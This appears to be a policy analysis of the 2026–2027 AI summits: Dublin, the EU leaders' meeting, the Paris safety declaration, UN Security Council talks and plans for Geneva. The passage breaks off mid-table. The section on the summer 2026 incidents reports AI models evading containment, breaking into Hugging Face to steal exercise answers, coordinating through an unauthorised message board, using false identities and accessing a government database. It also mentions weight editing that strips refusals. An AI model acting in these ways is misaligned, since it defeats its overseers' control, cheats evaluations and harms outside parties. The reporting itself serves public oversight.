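The summit opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that the Commission and the Irish presidency organised to discuss and showcase the development and use of AI in Europe. The month ended in Brussels on 17 November with the Commission's Apply AI Summit.

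### Who spoke

*At Ireland's AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026), published five days before the summit, counted 45 speaking slots on the official agenda. Company executives and business groups had 37 of them. Three European commissioners, three Irish ministers and the Taoiseach (prime minister), Micheál Martin, had seven more, and a trade unionist had the last. No academics or civil society organisations were listed.

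Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent slots. Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and Nvidia were on panels, as were European companies such as SAP and Mistral. A panel on health consisted of speakers from three large pharmaceutical companies and an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, with nobody from a health authority or a patients' group. Civil society had at least some place at each earlier AI summit, but it had no speaker in Dublin. The government had not published the guest list, so outsiders could not tell who would be in the audience.

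Counting slots is a crude measure because it gives a short conversation the same weight as a keynote and groups together companies that want different things, such as American developers and the European firms that hope to replace them. But a finer measure would probably have looked worse for the organisers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the morning's keynote, while the trade unionist shared ten minutes with Technology Ireland, an employers' group.

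Even that slot was a late addition. In July Irish unions complained publicly that workers had no representative at the summit, including on a planned panel about AI in the workplace. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) reports that the organisers added a speaker from the Communications Workers' Union after members of parliament had challenged the minister in charge at a committee hearing. A summit host has to answer only to its own parliament, not to anyone abroad, for its choice of speakers.

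John Bohan of the same union helped organise a two-day Workers' AI Counter Summit with groups including Oxfam and the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19. He told Carolan that debates about AI were "massively one-sided in favor of corporate interests". The Centre for Digital Ethics planned its own discussion about the human values technology should serve. On the day, protesters outside the venue carried placards about the environmental, social and military effects of AI. Delegates also had to pass a picket of public sector workers striking over pay.

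Critics linked the government's approach to Ireland's dependence on American technology companies. Microsoft and Apple alone paid about 40 per cent of Irish corporation tax in 2025. This revenue gives the government a motive to please such companies, but it does not explain the whole programme, because a conference on AI and competitiveness would have attracted many of the same speakers in any European capital.

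### The organisers' case

Smyth argued that the summit would help businesses, especially small ones. On the eve of the event, *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), an article in the Irish regional newspaper the Anglo Celt, reported that she wanted small Irish firms to learn how they could benefit from AI. They could meet some of the largest developers there and find out about state funding. She acknowledged that some people feared for their jobs but hoped that AI would create new ones, and pointed to €150 million the government had set aside for training in AI and digital skills. In her summit speech, reported in the Anglo Celt's *Ireland building an 'AI-ready nation'* (2026), she supported "responsible and human-centric AI", so that people could enjoy the benefits without "needing to worry" about safety or harms.

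A business audience does need business speakers, but this argument suits a trade fair better than an event that was also supposed to shape European policy. Ireland was then chairing negotiations on how companies may use personal data to train AI, and several of the companies on stage had a direct interest in the outcome. The government brought them together with commissioners and officials but gave no speaking slot to privacy or consumer groups. Adding a few speakers from those groups to a programme of 45 slots would not have made the event less useful to small firms.

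There is no sign that the summit changed the Omnibus text. Governments agreed their position a week later and still refused to narrow the definition of personal data.

Several people who attended told Carolan they thought the summit was mostly a national branding exercise. Ministers had described similar aims in more positive terms. In March Burke expected it to "attract further investment", and Smyth wanted it to cement Ireland's role as the "premier destination for the next generation of technology".

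### How safety came up anyway

The summit followed a series of incidents in which AI agents had gone rogue. A co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots" of the technology's potential for harm, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said that hacking and rogue AI undermined trust in the technology. But her opening address also presented Europe as the future "AI continent" and promoted the EU's spending on "AI factories", computing centres built around supercomputers. An editorial in The Irish Times (2026) on the same day called the questions raised by the acceleration of AI "real, serious and potentially existential".

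Martin was more optimistic. He urged critics of AI to focus on the positives and said it would not displace people in the public service, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He also announced a new forum on how AI affects workplaces. Yet three weeks earlier he had endorsed a call at the United Nations for greater oversight of advanced AI models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026). Virkkunen had also said in September that the Commission would keep pursuing an international agreement on AI safety, despite American resistance. Both evidently cared about AI safety, but Ireland had not designed the Dublin summit to address it.

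The government also missed an opportunity to obtain promises from companies, as the hosts in Seoul and New Delhi had done at their summits. Six American AI and chip companies had recently joined a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and Carolan noted that five of them would be on stage in Dublin. Ireland does not appear to have asked for promises, although a presidency is as free to do so as any other summit host.

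### The Dublin Declaration

At the summit, the government launched a start-up incubator, a cabinet subcommittee and the Dublin Declaration on Trustworthy, Safe and Sovereign Artificial Intelligence, which has six points of agreement. *Dublin declares AI is a good thing* (Kitson, 2026), a podcast from the Irish site TechCentral.ie, predicted that the declaration would be the one thing people remembered about the summit. Its title includes the word "safe", a small change from New Delhi, where governments had endorsed a declaration that did not mention safety. But the title lists safety between trust and sovereignty, and sovereignty caused the most argument in Ireland.

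In a separate section on sovereignty, the declaration's signatories promise to "reduce critical dependencies" and say they want organisations in Europe to keep control of their own data, knowledge and AI systems. The columnist Marie Boran objected that they never define sovereignty or name the country on which Europe depends, which is plainly the United States (Boran, *The Dublin Declaration says there's safety in independence*, 2026).

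Boran thought this vagueness was convenient for Ireland. The consultancy KPMG had counted 72 working data centre buildings in the country for the government, with 88 per cent of their capacity in very large facilities on nine sites. It gave Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft as examples of operators. Data centres used 23 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, compared with 28 per cent for all homes. American law allows US authorities to order an American company to hand over data stored in Dublin. She also pointed out that Smyth signed the declaration for Ireland and then introduced Microsoft's president as the keynote speaker.

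In November 2025, Ireland signed the Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty, whose signatories agreed that sovereignty did not mean isolation or protectionism, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025). On this view, Europe needs to be able to make its own decisions about technology but can still buy from American companies. A government that holds this view should identify which dependencies are critical, and the Dublin Declaration does not do so.

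The declaration has no standing in EU law. The EU treaties provide for three kinds of binding act (regulations, directives and decisions) and two non-binding ones (recommendations and opinions), and a declaration signed by ministers is none of these. It does not amend the AI Act, and no court or regulator can enforce it. It is not a position of the Council either, because governments signed it individually. Ireland's presidency made it more prominent but gave it no extra legal weight. At most, the Commission or a later presidency could cite it as evidence of what the governments that signed it wanted.

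The declaration also has limited political weight because Italy and Spain did not sign it. Both are among the EU's four most populous members, and Spain had chaired the negotiations that produced the deal on the AI Act. The declaration contains no explanation for their absence. They may have objected to the text or just been slow to approve it, as some governments were in New Delhi. Either way, Ireland won less support within the EU while chairing its Council than France had with a standalone summit in 2025, when all 27 members signed the Paris statement.

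### The leaders' meeting of 13 November

Costa brought the EU's 27 leaders to Dublin a month later. The day before, Martin had hosted about 50 leaders from across Europe at a summit of the European Political Community, which includes countries outside the EU. Costa wrote in his invitation letter that "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders' level, is now needed" on the opportunities that AI offers and how it will transform Europe's economies (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*). Stanciuc described the agenda as competitiveness first, with funding, red tape and guardrails as the main subjects.

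Two outsiders were there to brief the leaders: Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. This was much more balanced than the October summit, where nearly every speaker from outside government came from business. It also gave one of the industry's best-known critics an audience with the leaders who set the EU's general direction.

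Independence from American suppliers would not by itself make AI safer. Mistral is the leading European alternative to the American developers, and more European computing power would help it compete. It is also one of the companies that promised a safety framework in Seoul and had not published one by July 2026. Leaders who want both sovereignty and safety will have to ask European developers to do more about safety than Mistral has done so far.

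### The gigafactory dispute

The leaders' most concrete problem was the EU's plan for seven AI "gigafactories". These would be very large data centres with advanced processors, cloud services and fast connections, so that European companies could train and run models without renting computing power from American companies. InvestAI, the investment plan that the Commission launched at the Paris summit, set aside €20 billion of its promised €200 billion for them.

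By November 2026 the plan had stalled after months of delays and funding problems. According to Stanciuc, governments were fighting over how much of the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget should go to competitiveness, and the gigafactories were caught up in that dispute. Such disputes are hard to settle because a single government can hold up the long-term budget, which the Council must adopt unanimously and with Parliament's consent.

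Leaders were unlikely to settle this in one discussion in Dublin, because they had not yet agreed the budget. The Irish presidency did have some responsibility for the budget, since it was preparing the leaders' negotiations. This work probably matters more to whether anyone builds a gigafactory than a summit with a keynote from Microsoft does, though it attracts far less attention.

### What the leaders concluded about safety

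The leaders discussed how to build a European AI industry while making sure companies develop the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). They do not appear to have reached any joint conclusions on safety. They also had less time for AI than Costa had planned, because American envoys had flown into Dublin to meet Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, and Ukraine was added to the agenda.

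The European Council does not pass laws, but its discussions can have large consequences. EU leaders' call for simpler rules in Budapest in 2024, for example, led to the omnibus packages. In Dublin, they could have asked the Commission for something equally specific on safety, such as more staff for the AI Office or a proposal for an international agreement. They made no such request, so Hinton's briefing gave the Commission nothing to carry out, though it may have changed some leaders' minds.

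### Whose agenda it was

Smyth claimed that Ireland could shape the European agenda. Dozens of European academics also assumed that the presidency had considerable influence, but they didn't want Ireland to have it. In an open letter in the Financial Times, they argued that Ireland's reliance on giant foreign companies created "insurmountable conflicts of interest" and that it should withdraw from any role in data regulation and taxation.

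Scott (2026) argued in *Blaming Ireland Misses Where Europe's Digital Agenda is Really Set* that Ireland's digital priorities closely followed those that Ursula von der Leyen had pursued since starting her second term as Commission president in 2024, including simpler rules, wider use of AI and digital sovereignty. In his view, the Dublin summit was an extension of the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, and people who disliked this direction should complain to Brussels. He also thought Ireland's critics were holding it to an unusual standard, because nobody had made comparable calls for France to step aside when it chaired talks on farm policy in 2022, although it was the biggest recipient of EU farm funding.

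The record mostly supports Scott on the choice of subjects. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus before Ireland took the chair, and it organised European AI Innovation Month with Ireland. The summit's final theme could have come from a Commission document, and Ireland had endorsed digital sovereignty a year before the Dublin Declaration. Nothing on the October programme was new to the EU, which fits Vaznonytė's view that a presidency today has almost no power to put a new issue on the agenda.

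Scott's argument works less well for the summit itself. Ireland did not have to hold one, and no Commission plan required it to give 37 of 45 speaking slots to business or to leave out academics. Scott wrote in July, before the full list of speakers was available. The Commission's agenda was also wider than the summit's, since Virkkunen was seeking an international agreement on AI safety at the same time. Ireland chose the part of that agenda that suited a country trying to keep its many technology companies. The French comparison shows that conflicts of interest are common among presidencies, but it does not show that they are harmless.

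The academics also worried about the Omnibus, but Ireland had less freedom there. It wrote the compromise texts, but 26 other governments could reject them, and the position the governments reached in October did not give companies everything they wanted. Ireland's enforcement record is mixed. Its privacy regulator has taken years to act against companies such as Meta and TikTok, but Scott noted that by mid-2026 it had imposed more than €4 billion in fines, the most of any EU data protection authority.

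Ireland had the least influence over the leaders' meeting. Costa chose the subject and wrote the invitation, which fits the earlier finding that holding the presidency makes no overall difference to what the heads of government discuss. The dangers of AI were more prominent at Costa's meeting than at Ireland's own summit, where the government was free to set the agenda.

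## The Paris Declaration of November 2026: a small group of states and companies

Frontier safety returned to leaders' agendas in the second half of 2026, but mostly outside the AI summit series and the EU presidency. On 9 November, four days before the EU's leaders discussed AI in Dublin, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on frontier safety at the Élysée Palace. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. They promised a common way of evaluating frontier models, mechanisms for shutting models down, and better reporting of serious incidents, but qualified nearly every promise. They also named loss of control as a risk; France had left it off the agenda of its own summit in February 2025. The United States, China, the EU as a body, Google and Meta did not sign.

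### The incidents of summer 2026

In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, attributed the new urgency to two sets of accidents. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they were trying to solve. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude, also supposed to be offline, entered a company's systems without permission and used false identities to try to release malicious code. Barrot thought it would be naive to assume that governments had heard about every such case.

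In September, the UN's scientific panel on AI described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated the July attack through an unauthorised message board, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. Australia's prime minister then disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

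Before the 2025 summit, Macron's envoy had said there was no evidence that AI could escape human control. The July attack made that position much harder to defend, because models had left a closed test and attacked another company. The attack lasted only five days, far short of the permanent loss of control that some researchers fear. Other governments also took notice. At the UN General Assembly's annual debate that September, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements, up from just five statements four years earlier.

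### Evian and the Call for Control

The Paris signatories listed five earlier efforts as groundwork for their declaration: the G7's Hiroshima process, the companies' Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and a meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September. Seoul is the only AI summit on the list. They left out the Bletchley Declaration and the statement from France's own summit, probably because neither had asked companies for anything specific.

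France chaired the G7 in 2026 and hosted its leaders at Evian in June. The Paris Declaration credits the AI meeting there with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation, but does not attribute any particular commitment to it. Among the G7 members, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed the declaration in Paris in November, while Germany, Italy and the United States did not.

The Call for Control was more specific. Norway and Finland led it, and by 22 September, when NewsIreland.EU published the text, it had been endorsed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries included Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and eight EU members, among them Germany, Spain and Ireland. France, Britain, Japan, the United States and China were not on the list.

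The endorsers made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
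3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third request went further than any declaration from the AI summit series. Ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose shared risk thresholds but never did. The Call assumed that governments would agree on such thresholds and would need somewhere to meet when a model crossed one. But the endorsers asked only that states "explore" the institution. They also did not commit to making tests mandatory in their own countries, although as governments they could have.

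### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the Security Council's monthly rotating presidency in September 2026, and Barrot used it to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the subject therefore fell within the Council's responsibility for international security.

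This was agenda-setting in Jonas Tallberg's sense, by a rotating chair with only a month in office. It also shows how a chair can raise a subject a powerful member would rather avoid. The United States, as a permanent member, can veto a resolution but not a meeting.

Barrot called in the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hit by the July attack. Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's scientific panel. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what each wanted.

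All four supported better incident reporting. Bengio proposed a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism. Altman wanted a fast way to report and classify incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and critical infrastructure operators about new threats. Amodei suggested a notification system for incidents that affect global security. Delangue went furthest, suggesting that companies should have to share complete records of their AI agents' actions.

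They differed more on what else governments should do. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways to verify that states complied. Altman said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe. Delangue was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling powerful AI, and warned against making decisions out of fear. He wanted wider use of open-source AI, which would also suit his company's business.

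The governments were further apart than the companies. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council he agreed with the executives that preventing a disaster could not be left to them (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global structures. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted countries to build their own expertise and share good practice with each other, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*.

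China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. According to Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia agreed that people had to remain in control of AI but wanted each state to set its own controls. Russia also insisted that any dialogue be between governments, which would leave little room for the companies France had just invited to speak.

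The United States opposed global rules, so the Council was very unlikely to adopt any. Governments that wanted to do more had to work with whoever was willing.

### Who signed in Paris

Macron invited researchers, practitioners and companies to the Élysée as part of an initiative called Global Tech Thinkers, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). About 50 people took part, many of them by video. They included Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

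The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government explains why.

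The wording also differs in one place. In the versions that the Netherlands and the Élysée published, the signatories call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian version, which may be an earlier draft, omits verification. The omission matters because verification would let governments check whether companies and other states were complying with an agreement.

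Britain signed the declaration after refusing to sign the 2025 Paris statement, which it said did not address the harder questions about national security. The new declaration covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so signing it was consistent with that explanation. Britain also signed even though the United States did not, which weakens the suspicion that it follows Washington on AI.

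But the group was smaller than the one behind the Call for Control. Only five of the Call's 20 countries appear on the Dutch list. Germany, Spain, Ireland and Singapore are among those missing, and so is von der Leyen. Of the countries that have hosted an AI summit, only France and Britain signed. The declaration remained open to new signatories, so some of these governments may still join.

The list of nine companies is also less impressive than its length suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading frontier developers, but Black Forest Labs is best known for image generation and Synthesia for video, which have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. Five of the nine, including Mistral, had already made the Seoul commitments, with mixed results.

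### What they promised, and the qualifications

The declaration has three parts, on evaluation, accountability and information sharing. The table lists the main promises.

| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for testing models and managing risks | Builds on existing frameworks; no deadline |
| Publication | Findings in a standard format and a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
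| Safety standards | "Strict compliance" throughout a model's life | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Outside evaluators | Developers will support independent evaluation | "Where appropriate", and consistent with existing practice |
| Shutdown | Developers will have ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Only operations within their control |
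| Incidents | Timely sharing of information about serious incidents | Signatories only "recognize the value" of better arrangements |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns must be about systemic risks and have reasonable grounds |

The common framework would focus on misuse, particularly for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It would also cover risks from models that act more independently or pursue aims their developers did not intend. It is far more specific about danger than the declarations of 2025 and early 2026. But the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so even if better tests showed how dangerous a model is, they would have no agreed point at which a company should hold it back.

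The effect of the promise of strict compliance depends on where a company is based. If the competent authorities have set demanding standards, the company probably has to follow them already, but if they rely on voluntary measures, as the US government largely does, there may be little to comply with. Governments also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in other countries, but did not say who that should be.

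The shutdown commitment is the most useful new promise. It covers training and internal use, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Developers also accepted it without the qualifier "as appropriate". But they promised only to be able to stop a model and, unlike in Seoul, did not specify any circumstances in which they would do so. They also did not say who could order a shutdown or whether anyone outside the company would check that the mechanism worked.

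The mechanism would also be of limited use once a model runs on someone else's computers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy that the company cannot switch off, and the same would be true if a model copied itself elsewhere. People can also edit published weights so that a model no longer refuses harmful requests, a technique called abliteration. Developers acknowledged this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open models, but they did not promise any particular safeguard.

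All four speakers at the Security Council had asked for incident reporting, so it should have been the easiest subject. The signatories agreed on the value of classifying incidents the same way and sharing "precursor signals", meaning signs of danger before serious harm occurs. But they committed only to exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no time limit for reports, although the EU's code of practice and California's law both do. The declaration adds little for a company that already follows those rules, but it could matter more in countries like Canada and Japan if their governments use it to write their own rules.

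CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc, and that is a fair description. Still, some demanding critics of the industry supported it. The Canadian list includes Bengio's organisation LawZero and SaferAI, which gave most companies' safety frameworks very low scores in 2025.

One likely reason for the weak wording is that the companies signed the same text as the governments and so had to accept every sentence. The Call for Control, which no company signed, asked for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international institution, but the Paris Declaration includes neither. The promise on whistleblowers, which only governments have to carry out, is also more direct than most of what developers accepted.

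### Washington's own arrangements

The US government refused to sign, but it was addressing frontier risks by dealing with American companies itself, which it preferred. It used its own testing framework, direct requests to restrict access to particular models, and a voluntary safety accord that six AI and chip companies had joined by October 2026.

These arrangements have affected model releases more directly than anything agreed in Paris. But they depend on the administration's continued interest. Other governments have no formal part in them, even though a model that escapes from an American laboratory could cause damage abroad, as the Australian case showed.

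The United States held separate talks with China. On 24 September, the day after the Security Council met, President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on AI incidents. Axios reported that the United States had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about such incidents.

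The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that neither side's written statements included this agreement.

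The US-China dialogue therefore involves the two most important governments but has produced little that outsiders can examine. The Paris signatories published their promises in full, but they have much less control over the technology than those two governments do.

### Whether a small group is enough

The main objection to the Paris approach is that two countries control most of the computing power. The United States has around three-quarters of the capacity behind the leading AI supercomputers and China roughly 15 per cent, according to a UN panel report covered by The Next Web (2026). Companies in the two countries also build most frontier models. If those two governments stay outside an agreement, its members cannot inspect most of the relevant data centres or order anyone to stop a training run there.

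A related problem is that Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, have not made the same promises. If only some of the leading developers made a demanding promise, they would face the same competitive pressure that led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, though the Paris commitments probably require too little for this to matter much yet.

Supporters of small groups can point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not, so middle-sized countries can obtain promises directly from American companies. A small group can also move quickly. The Paris meeting took place less than seven weeks after the Security Council meeting, and the signatories agreed to language on loss of control that neither of the two previous summits had produced.

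The choice of subject and the attitude of the US government seem to have mattered more to that success than the small number of participants. A large group had also reached agreement at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a warning about loss of control.

The better argument is that a small group can do practical work that others adopt later. If the signatories agreed on what counts as a serious incident and published comparable test results, the US-China dialogue could use the same definitions. The declaration assigns part of this work to the international network of AI safety institutes, of which the United States was a founding member. Britain could then take the results to the G20, which includes both the United States and China, although Kratsios's speech suggests that the US government would resist making them global standards.

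The signatories went ahead without the most powerful states but still secured few firm obligations. They could impose some themselves without American or Chinese consent. Britain, Japan, Canada and France are large markets, and each could require any company that sells frontier models there to report serious incidents and accept independent tests, as the EU already does in part. Such rules would also cover Google and Meta, even if they never sign.

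## Geneva, June 2027: preparing the next summit and reforming the series

The AI summit series resumes in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland, the host, has chosen a theme that covers investment, development and safety, but has not specified what it wants governments and companies to agree on. Members of the Swiss parliament want the summit to focus on the most serious risks. Researchers convened by the University of Oxford want to reform the series so that attention to frontier safety no longer depends on each host's interests. The United Nations has also started its own annual meeting on AI governance, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

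### What Switzerland has decided

The Swiss communications office, BAKOM, announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) that the summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government has set two priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Neither mentions frontier AI, and the second concerns how people use AI rather than how companies develop it, which was the focus of the Bletchley Park summit.

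According to BAKOM, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, attended the Bletchley Park and Paris summits and announced in Paris that Switzerland was interested in hosting. When the government declared in June 2025 that it intended to host, it saw a chance to highlight international law, fundamental rights and Swiss research. By September 2026 Rösti was putting investment first, telling a forum in Bern that the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He expected Swiss companies and researchers to supply most of the innovation, and saw trust as the task of governments. France and India had also used their summits to promote national industries.

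On 12 August 2026 the Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti is a physicist who ran CERN, the international particle physics laboratory in Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She will help decide the summit's practical focus, recruit senior participants and suggest initiatives. Several ministries are preparing the summit, led by Rösti's.

The Federal Council (2026), Switzerland's cabinet, puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs, which Rösti considers a fairly small budget. It has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes. The promise is sensible after Dublin, where business took most of the speaking slots, but it does not cover the choice of speakers.

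The "Road to Geneva" series of preparatory events is open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Bern forum was one of these events. Its organiser, the industry association digitalswitzerland, is an official partner of the summit and plans a large side event and a Swiss AI Action Plan. The Social Science Research Council's event listing, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, places the summit alongside AI for Good, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs every year, and PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI.

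### What the consultations asked for

The Swiss government invited the foundation ICT4Peace to organise a first workshop on the summit's aims (ICT4Peace, 2026). It took place on 1 April 2026 at the GenAI Zürich AI conference, with 42 participants and two Swiss ambassadors among the moderators. The organisers also received 55 written submissions. *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace, 2026) cautions that the results are not statistically representative. Most participants worked in Switzerland, and they included staff from Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia.

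Participants were frustrated with summits that produce principles and nothing to implement them. They asked for a few products that people could use afterwards, such as audit templates, guidance for small firms, and open AI models in several languages. Switzerland already has one such model, Apertus. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace recommended five priorities:

1. Trusted and open AI infrastructure.
2. Practical tools for governing AI.
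3. AI literacy and wider adoption.
4. Human rights and humanitarian law, including military uses of AI.
5. Access and training for smaller states.

They also wanted Switzerland to set up a process before the summit for following up on the results. Some contributors proposed a permanent platform in Geneva.

Frontier safety is not one of the five priorities, and some workshop participants wanted less "risk rhetoric". But several of the proposed tools would help with frontier safety, including standard formats for incident reports, methods for adversarial testing, and safety evaluations that different countries could compare. The signatories of the Paris Declaration of November 2026 want much the same tools but have not yet produced them. A summit about practical tools could therefore contribute to frontier safety, provided the leading developers helped design them.

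Civil society groups gave their views separately, at an online workshop that Swiss officials co-hosted on 6 May. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that more than 65 people from five regions took part. Participants in every regional group wanted the summit to start from human rights. They asked Switzerland to pay for travel, help with visas, and give civil society a formal part in setting the agenda. They also proposed a public register listing who is responsible for each commitment and when it is due, with reviews between summits.

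The register may be the best idea in either consultation. It would cost little and would not require governments to agree on new rules. After the Seoul summit, private groups such as METR and the Midas Project had to work out which companies had published a safety framework, and their counts did not always match.

### Pressure from the Swiss parliament

In July 2026 Rösti called for the leanest possible international framework for regulating AI (*Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, 2026). But by October, members from every parliamentary group in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, wanted global AI risks to be central to the summit, Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*.

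One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, wants the Geneva summit to produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, comparable to existing rules for nuclear energy and systemically important banks. In *Parldigi direkt*, a column on the IT news site Inside IT, Andrey (2026) also objects that companies still mostly test their own models. He suggests that Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity become an independent tester whose findings other countries would accept. He writes that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament adopt a cross-party motion for a more ambitious summit.

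The government has rejected what appears to be a separate and more specific motion from the Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 colleagues. They want the government to use the summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on severe risks from the most capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government shares some of their concern. Its caution is understandable, because the United States opposes global rules and might send a junior delegation, or none, to a summit that opened treaty talks. But de Ventura is asking only for a process to begin, and a host can start one with willing governments, as Norway and Finland did when they gathered support for the Call for Control.

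### Who hosts after Geneva

The United Arab Emirates is the likely host in 2028. Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, said he looked forward to working with the Emirates when he announced in New Delhi that Geneva would host the 2027 summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) described the Emirates as "set to host" the following one. According to Hickok and colleagues, the Emirates had announced that it would also co-host in 2027, but nobody had confirmed either plan. The Swiss government's August announcement does not mention a co-host.

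In May, Swiss officials told the Global Network Initiative workshop only that the Emirates and Japan had "expressed interest" in hosting future summits. Because the series has no rule for choosing hosts, a government becomes the next host when it offers and the current host accepts.

### The Oxford Martin design choices

In January 2025 Velasco and colleagues proposed a more orderly arrangement in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese researchers, two Google DeepMind employees and Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's preparations for the Bletchley Park summit. They set out the main options for running the series, with the advantages and drawbacks of each.

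| Question | Option | Advantage | Cost | Existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts? | Fixed rotation among core members | Predictable, and every member gets a turn | Some hosts will be poorly prepared | G7 |
| | Bidding, with a vote by members | Hosts have the money and the will | Favours rich countries and causes rivalry | UN climate conferences |
| | Rotation among regions | Wider representation | Regions differ in capacity and interests | G20 |
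| | Joint hosting | Shares costs and brings in different views | Co-hosts may disagree and stall | Seoul summit |
| Who runs it? | Light: the host and a small working group | Cheap and flexible | Records and experience get lost | G7 |
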